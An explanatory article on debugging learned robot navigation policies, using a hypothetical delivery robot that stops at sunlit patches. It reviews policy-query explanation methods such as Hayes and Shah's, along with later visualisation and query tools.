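# Explaining learned robot policies to their developers: policy queries, obstacle inspection and debugging

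## What does a developer need to know when a learned robot policy misbehaves?

Reinforcement learning produces a robot controller by trial and error. An engineer writes a formula that scores outcomes, a program acts in a simulator (sometimes on the real machine) for a very large number of steps, and a training algorithm keeps adjusting the program to raise its score. The result is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose weights come from training. Such networks steer legged robots over rubble and drones through clutter. They contain no readable rule such as "brake for objects closer than one metre", so when a robot brakes for no visible reason, its developer can't easily find the cause. Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of research that tries to make such behaviour understandable. It has produced programs that answer questions about a robot's behaviour in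 words, methods that compute what the robot would have done in an altered situation, and methods that identify which part of a scene it reacted to.

### States, observations and rewards

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) describes the setting as a loop. At each step the robot acts, the world enters a new state, and the robot receives a numerical reward and a new observation. The state is the full situation, including walls, people, the robot's own speed and anything else that affects what happens next. The observation is the sensor data, which can omit or distort parts of the state. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (2018) reports only one kind of failure on its physical robot, caused by obstacles, such as human feet, that lay below the robot's lidar. A lidar measures distances with laser light, and a 2D lidar does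 so in one flat slice of the room. *RangeNav* (2026) describes a similar problem with forward-facing depth cameras, where a turning robot can hit something beside it that the camera does not cover.

The policy is the learned function that maps observations to an action or to probabilities of actions. Some policies also have memory, so earlier observations influence the current action.

Rewards come from the engineer's formula, which can be long. Rudin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Parkour in the Wild*, use fourteen terms to fine-tune a four-legged robot. One of them, "Don't wait", subtracts a point whenever the robot's body moves slower than 0.2 metres per second. Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which later ones count for less:

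$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value function predicts this return, and a Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Some algorithms learn Q-values and pick the action with the highest one. Others train a network that outputs action probabilities directly, with or without a value function, so a developer may not have Q-values to inspect.

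*Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes a debugging routine built around rollouts, which are single runs of the policy from a starting state. The developer loads a saved policy, runs it often enough to cover the range of situations, looks for patterns, changes something and retrains. The paper notes that this is awkward because developers usually see the state in a different form from the one the policy receives. In a pendulum task, the policy receives three numbers (the sine and cosine of an angle, and a speed of rotation), while the developer watches a drawing of a pendulum.

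### A robot stops in an empty corridor

A hypothetical delivery robot has a camera and a 2D lidar. Several times a second, its policy chooses one of four actions: forward, left, right or stop. When the sun shines through a window onto the floor of an empty corridor, the robot stops in front of the bright patch and stays there. The developer has the logs, a video and the network, but at least five different faults would produce the same video.

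The sensor reading may be wrong. *Autonomous Vehicle Navigation with LIDAR using Path Planning* (2022) lists phantom lidar readings, which can come from reflections off walls or cross-talk between sensors, and notes that bright sunlight can make a lidar miss obstacles. Only a phantom reading would explain why the corridor robot stopped, since missed readings should not make an empty corridor look blocked. *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments* (2019) reports similar trouble with a depth camera. A planner that built its map from depth images reached the goal in 98% of simulated tasks but only 40% of twenty trials on a real wheeled robot. The camera missed shiny bicycle frames, black tyres and thin chair legs, and the map got much worse when sunlight came through a window. Such faults need a filter, a shield or another sensor, because retraining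 the corridor robot's policy would not remove the phantom reading.

The sensors may also be working while the policy has learned a misleading cue. Suppose that bright floors in the simulated training buildings were mostly in front of glass doors, where the robot should stop. Brightness then predicts a door well enough that stopping at bright floors earns reward, so the network learns to do that. The developer has to add training scenes in which bright floors and obstacles appear separately, because more buildings like the old ones would reinforce the behavior. An odd cue isn't always harmful. Rudin and colleagues noticed that their robot sometimes had to bump into a table before it crouched, and concluded that the policy relies on joint sensing when the cameras fail.

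A badly specified reward can also stop a robot whose perception is perfect. Let a delivery earn 10 points, a collision cost 100, and standing still cost nothing. If driving on carries a probability p of collision, then, leaving the discount aside, driving on is worth

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

and stopping for good is worth 0. Above a risk of about 9% the best policy is to stand still for ever. Charge the robot 20 points in total for the wait and the threshold rises to about 27%. That is roughly the job of the "Don't wait" term. The repair here is to change the formula and train again, and it needs care, because the opposite error is just as easy to make. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (2024), policies that had trained with lidar noise took riskier paths, and on noisy maps the risk paid, since more runs reached the goal and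 its reward. Test scores can hide a fault of this sort too. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) warns that collision counts mean little without success rates, because a stalled robot touches nothing. One of the controllers it tested, with its lidar on, averaged 8.3 collisions per episode while succeeding 85% of the time. In a test outside its training conditions it averaged a healthier-looking 4.9, and never once succeeded.

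A fourth possibility is that sunlight on a floor never occurred in training at all. The network still has to output something, and in unfamiliar territory that something may be "stop". Seen from outside this looks just like the learned cue, and the repairs overlap, but here the developer only needs to add the missing variety. The 2019 experiments contain an encouraging case. A network that proposed waypoints from ordinary colour images, after training in simulation on heavily distorted copies of its images, completed 95% of the real trials and coped with the sunlit room. (It had learned by imitating an expert planner, so it is a relative of the policies under discussion and no more than that.)

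Finally, the fault may lie in the code around the policy, and the fix may be a single line. Suppose sunlight drowns out a lidar ray, the lidar reports "no return", and a preprocessing script turns that into a distance of zero. The policy then receives an obstacle touching the robot's bumper. Or suppose the policy gives "stop" a probability of 51% and "forward" 47%. The robot creeps forward if the code samples actions from these probabilities, but stands still until someone intervenes if the code always picks the most likely action. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) lists this misconfiguration, in which a policy is trained with random sampling but run without it, among the real faults it collects.

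Thomas and colleagues reviewed 2,787 posts and code-repository entries and identified 48 types of fault. Pairs of raters could read the developers' own discussion but still agreed poorly at first on what had gone wrong. They scored 0.546 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and the usual advice is to reject anything below 0.667. The score rose to 0.926 after they met and talked. The symptom alone is even less informative. Nikanjam and colleagues open with a program that should have learned to balance a pole but got stuck at a low reward. The developer reported bad performance, and the accepted diagnosis was that they had forgotten to let the program try random actions during training. The taxonomy of Thomas and colleagues has no entry for a dirty lens, and both collections come from people who were struggling to get software to learn, so they are a poor guide to how often each fault occurs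 in a robot in a building.

### Three questions about one stop

"Why did it stop?" runs together several questions that need different computations.

The developer may want to know what the policy does in general, such as in which situations the robot stops. The answer is a pattern over many states, and Hayes and Shah's query system was an early attempt to describe such patterns in words. If the robot stops before bright floors in every building, the likely cause is a visual cue the policy has learned or a gap in its training. If it stops wherever there is little room to pass, the reward is worth checking.

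A developer can also ask what would change the action, such as whether the robot would have driven on if the patch had been dimmer or half a metre to the left. To find out, the developer alters the situation and computes the policy's response. Many true answers are useless. For example, a closed door just ahead would have made the robot turn left, but this doesn't explain why it stopped.

A still narrower question is what in the scene caused this particular stop. The candidates might be the patch, the window frame and a phantom lidar point. In removal tests, the developer deletes them one at a time to see whether the robot moves. The cause of one stop can differ from the general pattern. A policy that tends to stop before bright floors may still have stopped this time because of the phantom point.

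A developer can find some faults without asking any of these questions. For example, they can catch the script that writes zeros by running one recorded scan through both the training code and the robot's code and comparing the outputs.

### Where is the obstacle?

On a modular robot, the developer can often look up the obstacle in the software. Nav2, an open-source navigation package, keeps a grid of the robot's surroundings in which each cell has a value from 0 (free) to 254 (occupied), according to Nav2's *Mapping and Localization*. Separate software layers write to this grid, and the obstacle layer adds what the lidar detects. The developer can read the rules for this in the settings. By default, according to Nav2's *Obstacle Layer Parameters*, the layer marks obstacles up to 2.5 metres away and up to 2 metres high. Another setting, "clearing", controls whether the software removes an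 obstacle once the laser passes freely through its cell. It is off by default, though the guide's example turns it on. With clearing off, the grid could still show an obstacle where a person walked past a minute ago.

If the corridor robot had used Nav2, its developer would open the grid in a viewer. If a cell on the sunlit patch were marked occupied, the developer would suspect the sensor or the marking rules, and if it were marked free, the planner.

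An end-to-end policy goes straight from sensor data to action and may have no such grid. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the network must learn the mapping step implicitly, in its weights and memory. Rudin and colleagues' earlier robot had a separate perception module, while their newer one feeds depth images directly to the policy. They report that when the newer robot missteps or hits an obstacle, they cannot tell a perception problem from a poor movement, and that they can no longer tune the parts separately. This is a judgement from practice rather than a measurement, but they have reason to favour the newer design. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) also acknowledges that end-to-end learning may hamper error diagnosis, but still uses it for its navigation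 task. Developers accept this drawback because end-to-end policies avoid hand-made interfaces between modules, which lose information.

Some designs fall in between. *AirDreamer* (2026) describes an earlier system, NavRL, that turns lidar and depth data into explicit occupancy maps and obstacle states and passes these to a learned policy. A developer can then check which obstacles the policy received, but not how the policy used them. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that some driving networks learn object detection or future occupancy as extra outputs. These outputs are worth inspecting, but a network may predict a free corridor and still output a command to stop, so an extra output does not prove that the action depended on it.

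With a fully end-to-end policy, "obstacle" has to mean something like "anything that makes the robot stop or swerve", so a patch of sunlight can be an obstacle. The developer must infer what counts as one from the robot's behaviour. Rudin and colleagues made a similar inference when they walked their robot up to a box until the box was too close for the camera to register. The robot climbed the box if they commanded it forward at once, but walked into the box if it stood for a few seconds first. They concluded that information about the box fades from the network's memory while the robot waits. No map recorded the box or its disappearance, and they found the fault by varying the wait.

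### A proposal from forestry

In section 3.5 of their survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) suggest that developers could query the policy of a robot navigating a forest, their running example, to learn why it stopped and what object it took for an obstacle. The suggestion is one sentence long and cites Hayes and Shah. No experiment supports it, since nobody built the forestry system and no developer used it to find a fault.

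The sentence also calls for more information than the cited method provides. According to the survey, Hayes and Shah's method answers questions of the form "When do you do X?" This covers when the robot generally stops, but not which object it took for an obstacle on one occasion. Answering that requires identifying a cause in the scene, and an end-to-end policy may have no stored object to report.

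Retzlaff and colleagues warn that an incorrect reward function may keep the robot from even basic navigation, and that explainability alone "will not be enough to discover all possible errors". They also want performance metrics and the judgement of forestry experts. Elsewhere in the survey, they repeat a caution that explanations of a half-trained network are unreliable because it has no coherent behaviour to explain. This is hard to reconcile with their proposal to use policy queries in the earliest phase of development, before the main training, since a query about stopping only makes sense once the robot stops with some regularity.

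The survey separates developers from two other audiences, domain experts and end users. Developers know how to build and interpret the model and can tolerate long, complicated explanations. Above all, they need explanations to be faithful, meaning that they match what actually determined the action. They also need to compare explanations across versions of a policy, to see whether last week's change had any effect. A domain expert, such as the manager of the building's deliveries, knows the work but not the network, and has to judge whether the robot is ready for that corridor. For end users, the survey recommends fast, concise, unobtrusive explanations. The clerk waiting for a parcel needs to know that the robot has stopped and whether to go and fetch it. A message like "obstacle ahead" might be enough for the clerk even if it is only loosely true, but it would mislead a developer who has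 to distinguish between five possible faults.

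## How can a robot answer "When do you stop?" and "Why didn't you move?"

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, proposed that a robot's own software could answer such questions using a log of what the robot did and a small vocabulary supplied by a programmer. Elizalde and colleagues (2008) and Khan and colleagues (2009) had earlier generated explanations for Markov decision processes, the formal models of states, actions, probabilities and rewards on which reinforcement learning rests. Elizalde's group identified the variable that mattered most to a recommended action, and Khan's group looked for the smallest set of reasons that showed the action was best. Both methods start from a written-out model of the process. The developer of the corridor robot has no such model, only a network and some logs, and Hayes and Shah's method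 needs little more than that.

### From running code to a sentence

The programmer first adds short tags, called annotations, to the robot's source code. These mark the variables that describe the situation and the functions that make the robot act. Whenever the program calls a tagged function, the software logs the call and the current values of the tagged variables. On the corridor robot, the tagged functions would be forward, left, right and stop. The variables might include the lidar distances, the robot's speed and a measure of how bright the floor ahead is. The method doesn't use the controller's internals, so it works the same way for a neural network as for ten lines of if-statements.

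Next the software assembles the log into a graph. Each node is a state, which includes only what the programmer chose to log, and each arrow is an action that led from one state to another. Counting the arrows gives the frequency of each action in each state. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) adapted the method to teams of robots in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their graph for three simulated search-and-rescue robots had 63 states and 577 transitions, which is already too much for a person to read.

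The developer's question has to fit a fixed template, such as "When do you [action]?", which determines how the software selects states. For "When do you stop?", it puts the states in which the robot stopped into a target set and the others into a non-target set. If the policy is partly random, someone has to decide what counts as a stopping state. In the version by Boggess and colleagues, a state counts if the robot was recorded stopping there even once. A stricter rule would count only states where stopping was the most common action.

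To turn a list of states into an answer, the software uses the vocabulary, a set of communicable predicates. Each predicate pairs a yes-or-no test on a state with a phrase. For example, one might test whether the shortest lidar distance is below one metre, with the phrase "an object is within one metre". Applying every predicate turns each state into a row of ones and zeros. Thousands of states can produce only a handful of different rows.

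Hayes and Shah shorten the description further with Quine-McCluskey minimisation, a procedure from the 1950s also used to simplify logic circuits. It looks for the shortest formula, built from "and", "or" and "not", that is true of every target row and false of every non-target row. The procedure merges pairs of target rows that differ in a single digit. For example, if the robot stops near an object whether or not the floor is bright, brightness drops out of the formula. The procedure then picks the smallest set of merged rows that still covers all the targets. A second template joins the corresponding phrases with "and" and "or" to form an English sentence.

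### One hundred logged states

Suppose the developer of the corridor robot logs 100 states and writes two predicates, "an object is near" and "a bright patch is ahead". The log contains four kinds of row:

| An object is near | A bright patch is ahead | Logged states | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 28 | stopped |
| yes | yes | 12 | stopped |
| no | yes | 10 | stopped |
| no | no | 50 | moved |

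For "When do you stop?" the first three rows are the targets. The first two differ only in the patch, so the software merges them into "an object is near". The second and third differ only in the object, so it merges them into "a bright patch is ahead". Together the merged rows cover all 50 stops, and the software prints "I stop when an object is near or a bright patch is ahead", which gives the developer a possible cause to investigate.

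If the log had contained no state with both an object and a patch, the software would have needed a rule for the missing row. The software could let the minimiser count that row either way. The answer would stay the same, but part of it would describe a combination that nobody had recorded. The software could instead describe only the recorded rows, which gives the clumsier "an object is near and no bright patch is ahead, or a bright patch is ahead and no object is near".

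"Why didn't you move?" is about a single state. Boggess and colleagues handle it by changing the sets so that the target set holds only that state and the non-target set holds every state in which the robot moved. For example, one of the ten stops with a patch and no object differs from the 50 moving states only in the patch, so the answer is "I didn't move because a bright patch is ahead."

In twelve of the stops, an object was near and a bright patch was ahead. The robot moved only when neither was present, so either predicate alone separates any one of these stops from the moving states, and the two formulas are equally short. The other stops don't affect the answer, because they belong to neither of the sets being compared. Which predicate the developer sees depends on how the program breaks ties.

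"What will you do when...?" starts from a condition instead of an action, and answering it needs no minimisation. The software selects the states that satisfy the condition and looks up their actions. For a bright patch, it finds 22 states, and the robot stops in all of them. For "no object is near", it finds 60 states, and the robot moves in 50 and stops in 10. The plain adaptation that Boggess and colleagues tried first would list every recorded action, so the robot would answer "move or stop". Their improved version reports the most frequent action, so the robot would answer that it is most likely to move. That answer is shorter and true, but it omits the 10 stops that the developer is looking for.

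Now delete the second predicate. Only two kinds of row remain. "Object near" has 40 stops, while "no object near" has 10 stops and 50 moves, and no formula can be exact about a mixed row. If the software goes with the majority, the answer becomes "I stop when an object is near." This answer has an understatement, the share of the robot's stops that the description misses, of

$$\frac{10}{50} = 20\%$$

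If the software instead counts the mixed row as a stopping row, the description covers every stop but also every other state, so the answer is in effect "always". Its overstatement, the share of described states in which the robot did something else, is 50 out of 100, or 50%.

The developer would notice at once that something was wrong with the second answer. The first is worse for debugging because it describes what the developer wanted, a robot that stops near objects, and gives no hint that ten stops are missing. Software could at least print the coverage beside the answer ("this describes 40 of 50 stops"). The developer would then know to write another predicate, though not which one.

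### Three demonstrations

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on three controllers, including one for a delivery robot on a four-by-four grid. Its policy came from a tabular learner, which stores its learned values in a table instead of a network, and the log held 250 actions. The answers state simple conditions, for example that the robot moves north when it is south of a delivery area and has the part. With 16 cells, and the robot either carrying a part or not, there would be only 32 situations, so a log of that length could cover nearly all of them. A log of the same length from a robot with a camera would cover far less of what the robot could encounter.

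In the second demonstration, a neural network controlled CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. This demonstration is the closest to the corridor robot because the policy is a learned network. But four numbers fully describe the state of CartPole, so the network doesn't have to interpret a scene and can't make errors in doing so.

The third demonstration involved a parts-inspection robot that ran on hand-written code, and it is the only one in which the answers led to the diagnosis of a fault. The experimenters had planted that fault in a different robot. What the queries helped to show was that the trouble lay outside the controller under questioning. That is a useful thing to learn in a factory, but it isn't evidence that the method can find an error inside a learned policy. (A later master's thesis did apply the method to a collaborative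 robot's learned policy.)

Hayes and Shah write in their abstract that the system facilitates "fault diagnosis by non-experts". The paper has no user study to support this claim, so readers can only judge from the printed sentences whether they would help somebody. None of the demonstrations tested whether the system could identify what a robot took for an obstacle, which is the use Retzlaff and colleagues had in mind for their forest robot.

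### The programmer's vocabulary

Every answer consists of predicates that a person wrote, and these need not correspond to anything the policy receives or uses. "A bright patch is ahead" takes some image processing to compute, and a developer who already suspects the sunlight will write it. Developers who don't suspect it will get the answer with the 20% understatement. Even with the predicate, a developer may be wrong about the details, since the network might respond to the window frame that appears with every patch.

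A predicate's data source also matters. Suppose a phantom lidar point caused some of the stops. If "an object is near" reads the raw lidar, the phantom makes it true, and the robot reports a nearby object in an empty corridor. In a simulator, the same predicate can read true object positions instead, so the log shows those stops with nothing near. Running both versions on one log would point to a sensor fault quite quickly. On the real robot, the developer would have to work out the true positions by going through the video by hand.

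Software can partly automate the choice of predicates. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a small decision tree for each number in the logged state. The tree splits the data at the values that best separate the policy's actions, and they used these values as the boundaries between "low" and "high". They compared this method with cutting each number at its median. To test the explanations, they turned them into rules and counted how often the rules gave the same action as the policy. With their own way of summarising the log, the decision-tree boundaries agreed with the policy more often than the median did on all four of their tasks. Agreement was 49% against 34% in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and 82% against 68% in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill.

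The words in an explanation can differ from their usual meaning, though. In one task, the policy tilts each simulated mobile-phone antenna up or down. Terra and colleagues note that an expert might call a signal-quality ratio "high" above 13 decibels, while a boundary of 10 separates the data better. An explanation that used 10 would agree with the policy more often but mislead the expert. The technique can also only divide numbers already in the log into ranges. It can't derive a term like "bright patch" from camera images, and the paper leaves visual input to future work.

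### "Because" without a cause

An answer such as "I didn't move because a bright patch is ahead" claims more than the computation behind it can support. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) classifies the answers of Hayes and Shah's system as explanations in which "why" means "what caused", and objects that they list conditions but leave out what the robot intends to achieve. For debugging, the more basic problem is that the algorithm has established only that patches separate the recorded stops from the recorded moves. If every patch lay under a window, a predicate for windows would separate them equally well. To find out which of the two matters, the developer would have to alter one and run the policy again, which is the idea behind counterfactual states.

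Boggess and colleagues found a clear case of this in a search-and-rescue simulation where a flying robot can rescue a victim only together with a ground robot. They used a direct adaptation of the 2017 method to answer when the flying robot rescues the victim. The answer was that it does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. This describes the log correctly, because these conditions did separate the rescues from everything else. But the fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with rescuing anyone, and the answer omits the need for a second robot.

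Their remedy is to filter the answers. A person who knows the task specifies in advance which robots, predicates and joint actions are relevant to each action, and the software ignores the rest. They tested filtered and unfiltered answers on 116 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, who had to predict or explain the robots' behaviour in multiple-choice questions. Participants averaged 5.2 correct responses out of 6 with the filter and 2.3 without it. The published sample questions offer yes or no for "when" and "why not" queries and six options for "what" queries. If the other questions had the same form, guessing would also score about 2.3, so the unfiltered answers seem to have given participants almost no help. The robots worked as intended, and the participants were not looking for faults.

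### Rare states, blank answers and long waits

The software can only describe what the robot did while it was being logged. Suppose the robot also stops before bright patches on the corridor floor, but the sun reaches the floor only for twenty minutes on winter mornings. A log from the afternoon contains no such stops, so the sentence "I stop when an object is near" fits the log perfectly, and its understatement measured on that log is zero.

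A longer log helps with this but can cause a different failure. Terra and colleagues ran trained neural-network policies for 10,000 steps on each of three standard tasks and applied the 2017 method with a "low" or "high" predicate for each number in the state. The method produced no explanation for CartPole or MountainCar. Every combination of lows and highs had occurred with the same action, so the shortest formula covering them all was "always". This is the same problem as the mixed row in the corridor example, on a larger scale. Hayes and Shah had also demonstrated the method on CartPole, but with predicates they chose themselves, so the failure probably reflects the coarse low/high predicates as much as the algorithm.

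On LunarLander, the method did produce an explanation, with about 57 conditions on average. Rules built from it agreed with the policy on 43% of the logged states, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible actions. On the antenna task, the rules agreed 72% of the time, and when Terra and colleagues let them control the antennas in place of the network, they earned about 5% less reward. The method can therefore summarise some policies fairly well and others poorly, and a developer can't tell which from reading the sentences. It is worth converting the answer back into rules and scoring them, as Terra and colleagues do. Even rules that often agree with the policy can perform badly. On CartPole, rules from Terra and colleagues' own summarising method agreed with the policy 73% of the time but earned only 17% of the best score when they controlled the cart, which the researchers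 attribute to mistakes in a few critical states.

The replacement for the minimiser groups similar rows into clusters and describes only the most common rows in each. It always produces an answer, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of predicates. With two levels per number, it did slightly worse than the 2017 method on LunarLander. With five or six levels, from "very low" to "very high", agreement averaged about 80% over the four tasks.

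The step that drops uncommon rows can hide the fault a developer is looking for. Terra and colleagues got the highest agreement by keeping rows until they covered 70% of each cluster, and they conclude that the remaining rows are mostly outliers. If all 50 of the corridor robot's stops land in one cluster, the software needs 35 stops to reach 70%. It keeps the row with 28 stops and the row with 12, which makes 40, and drops the ten stops in front of a bare patch of sunlight. The answer is then "I stop when an object is near", even though the developer wrote a predicate for bright patches. If those ten stops formed their own cluster, the answer would include them.

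The original procedure's computation time also limits how large the vocabulary can be. In the worst case, the work in exact minimisation grows roughly as 3 to the power of the number of yes-or-no variables, so each additional predicate about triples it. That is 59,049 for ten predicates and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The number of variables rises quickly for robot teams, because every predicate applies to every robot. On the laptop that Boggess and colleagues used, the unfiltered method answered a "when" query about three search-and-rescue robots in 72 milliseconds. With four robots, it had not finished after an hour, while the filtered version took 31 milliseconds.

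Newer systems have kept the minimiser and worked around the computation it needs. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, still use it for "When" and "Why not" questions about teams in which each robot acts on its own observations. In such teams, the log often can't establish which of two tasks came first. Their software marks those conditions as uncertain, so an answer may state that task A must be complete and that task B "may" need to be. In a search-and-rescue test with nine robots, their answer to a "when" question contained 9 certain and 2 uncertain conditions. A baseline that applied the 2017 method to each robot and merged the results gave 54, all stated as certain. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the newer method returned 153 conditions, all marked uncertain, while the baseline returned 267, all stated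 as certain. The newer method's answer reflects the uncertainty better, but developers couldn't use it to debug a robot.

Both systems by Boggess and colleagues rely on people to specify the relevant conditions beforehand. This suits a reader who wants to understand robots that behave sensibly, but not the corridor robot's developer. Most engineers would list objects, people and closed doors as relevant to stopping. A filter built from that list would remove "a bright patch is ahead" before the minimiser ran.

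## What other questions can a developer ask, and how are the answers produced?

Hayes and Shah's system answers questions that fit a fixed template, and each answer is a sentence. With later tools, a developer can click on an action in a chart, describe a sequence of events or pause a recording, and get back a diagram, a video clip or a repaired policy. For the corridor robot, a tool's usefulness depends largely on whether the developer must already suspect the sunlight before asking a question.

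### Rules from a decision tree

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a chart-based tool for people who don't specialise in reinforcement learning. The software fits a decision tree to the policy before anyone asks a question. A decision tree tests one feature of the state at a time against a threshold, and each leaf, where the tests end, specifies an action. Mishra and colleagues had access to every state in their three tasks, so they let the trees memorise the policy. The trees matched the policy's action in at least 99% of states.

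A developer asks "Why?" by clicking on an action. The software follows the path down the tree for the state in which the robot took that action, and merges the tests along it into ranges. If the tests on the corridor robot's path were for less than 6 metres of free space, brightness above 180, and more than 1 metre of free space, the answer would be "free space between 1 and 6 metres, and brightness above 180". To answer "When?", the software finds all the leaves with the action and shows the rules for the three that cover the most states, so it could leave out the rule for a rare kind of stop. It draws each rule as a coloured band through the relevant features, with a pie chart of how many states the rule covers.

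To answer "Why not move?", the software looks for the most similar state in which the policy does move, and shows the rules for both states together. It measures similarity by the straight-line distance between the states' feature values, so the choice of units can change the answer. Suppose the robot stopped with 4 metres of free space and a floor brightness of 200 on a scale of 0 to 255. It moved in one state with 4 metres and a brightness of 120, and in another with 9 metres and a brightness of 190. These states are at distances of 80 and about 11 from the stopped state, so the software picks the second, which draws attention to the extra free space. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 instead, the distances are about 0.3 and 5, and the software picks the first state, which differs only in brightness.

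Mishra and colleagues illustrate the tool with a simulated robot that can carry two boxes but only ever carries one. A fictional user picks a state in which the robot leaves a second box behind and asks why it moves east instead of picking the box up. The two rules differ in remaining capacity, and a "When?" query confirms that the robot picks up a box only when its hands are empty. These answers don't explain why training produced this behavior. The Q-values on screen show only that picking up the second box has a slightly lower expected return.

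The tool needs features that a person can read, so Mishra and colleagues left out tasks with image inputs. It is also impossible to list every state of a robot with a camera, so the tree for such a robot would have to generalise from a log. Its developer can therefore learn very little from the 99% figure.

### Graphs of what happens next

A developer can use a policy graph to check whether a robot that has stopped ever starts again, because the graph's arrows show which situations follow which. A rule for stopping doesn't include this information. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called CAPS that builds such graphs from at most 500 logged steps and a set of predicates that the user writes.

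CAPS first groups similar states into clusters. It does this with a tree as well, but one that learns to tell the logged states from artificial ones scattered evenly over the range of possible values, so that its leaves enclose the regions where real data are dense. A taller tree, with a greater height l, gives more and smaller clusters. The software picks the height that minimises

$$V(l) + H(l) + \lambda\,|C_l|$$

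Here V is the error in the expected returns that the graph implies, H measures how mixed the actions are within each cluster, and the last term adds a penalty λ for every cluster to keep the graph readable. Each cluster becomes a node, and the arrows between nodes are labeled with actions and probabilities. For the corridor robot, a "stopped" node whose only arrow led back to itself would suggest that the robot never recovers.

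A node's label lists the predicates that hold in more than a chosen share of its states. If all 50 of the corridor robot's stops form one node, an object is near in 40 of them (80%) and a bright patch is ahead in 22 (44%). The label is "an object is near" if the threshold is 50%, but both predicates qualify if it is 40%. The software joins predicates with "and" if they are strongly correlated and with "or" otherwise. These two are negatively correlated (about −0.56), so the label at 40% is "an object is near or a bright patch is ahead".

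This procedure avoids the blank answers of the 2017 method, though the result can contain little information. For one CartPole cluster where the older method produced nothing, the CAPS label describes the pole as standing up, the cart as moving left or right, and the cart as being on the left or in the middle, which excludes very little.

CAPS also outlines "critical" nodes in red, and the user can ask what would happen if the robot took another action at one of them. For policies that output probabilities, a node is "critical" if the policy strongly favours particular actions there. A node where the policy assigns 99% probability to stopping for sunlight would therefore get the same red outline as one where it assigns 99% to stopping for a wall.

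### Searching for a sequence of events

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) returns video instead of a description. The software runs the policy in a simulator beforehand, stores the runs, and evaluates every predicate on every frame. The developer then uses drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between. In earlier pilot studies, people could type freely, but they wrote requests such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", which are too vague for a search program.

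The software translates the menu choices into linear temporal logic over finite traces, a notation for statements about the order of events. The developer of the corridor robot could ask for clips in which the robot is driving with nothing near it and then stops, with nothing near it at any point. As a formula, this is

$$\text{moving} \land \neg\text{near} \land X\big(\neg\text{near}\ U\ (\text{stopped} \land \neg\text{near})\big)$$

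The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", X means "from the next frame", and U means "until". (Such formulas are easy to misread. In one of the paper's own worked examples, the two traces for "always Lane 1" are the wrong way round.)

| What happened in the recorded run | Does the query return it? |
|---|---|
| The robot drives down an empty corridor and stops at a sunlit patch | Yes |
| The robot stops at a delivery point with nothing near it | Yes, though nothing is wrong |
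| The robot drives up to a box and stops | No, and it shouldn't |
| A phantom lidar point appears and the robot stops | No, if "near" reads the raw lidar |
| Somebody walks past just as the robot brakes for a patch | No, because "near" becomes true |
| The robot is already standing at a patch when the log begins | No, because the clip must start with movement |
| The robot swerves around a patch without stopping | No |

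The developer doesn't need a predicate for sunlight to write this query. The obvious predicates are enough to find stops that have no obvious reason, and the developer can then see the bright floor in the video. This avoids much of the vocabulary problem in Hayes and Shah's method, but it leaves the interpretation to the developer, who may notice the window frame instead.

To find the clips, the software converts the formula into an automaton, a simple program that processes the log frame by frame and tracks how much of the formula is satisfied so far. A forward pass finds where a match ends, and a backward pass finds where it starts. The backward pass halts at the first possible start it reaches, so for this query it would return two frames, one with the robot moving and one with it stopped. Amitai and colleagues set minimum and maximum clip lengths, and here the developer would want at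 least a few seconds of lead-up.

In the user study of debugging, the interface showed up to four randomly chosen matching clips at a time, with an option to load more. If the corridor query matched 30 stops at delivery points and 10 at sunlit patches, the first four clips would all show stops at delivery points about 30% of the time. The developer could then load more clips or exclude delivery points from the query.

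An empty result is harder to interpret. Suppose the developer now suspects the patches, writes a predicate for them, and asks for clips in which the robot drives across one, but the software returns none. The policy may always stop at patches, or the stored runs may contain too few of them, since the software can only return recorded behaviour.

### Looking at the training data

A developer can't tell from recordings of the finished robot whether its training included sunlight on a floor. If it didn't, the developer needs to add it. Vizarel, a visualisation system built by Deshpande and colleagues in 2020, can help because it also displays the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which some training algorithms learn. Each entry in the buffer holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Vizarel projects these entries onto a two-dimensional map. Hovering over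 a point shows a picture of the state, and selecting a group of points plots their actions or rewards. Another view shows a whole run over time.

The corridor robot's developer could look for bright floors on the map. If there were none, a gap in training would be likely. If there were many, nearly all in front of glass doors, a misleading cue would be more likely. Algorithms that discard their experience after each update leave no such buffer, and a buffer of limited size may no longer hold experience from early in training.

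To direct attention to interesting points, Vizarel draws a point larger when its temporal-difference error is larger. This error is the gap between the return that the network predicted and a better-informed estimate one step later:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

In the paper's walkthrough, the errors for a simulated running robot vary widely. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign that the network overestimates its returns, and they suggest switching to an algorithm that corrects for this. They did not test the system with users.

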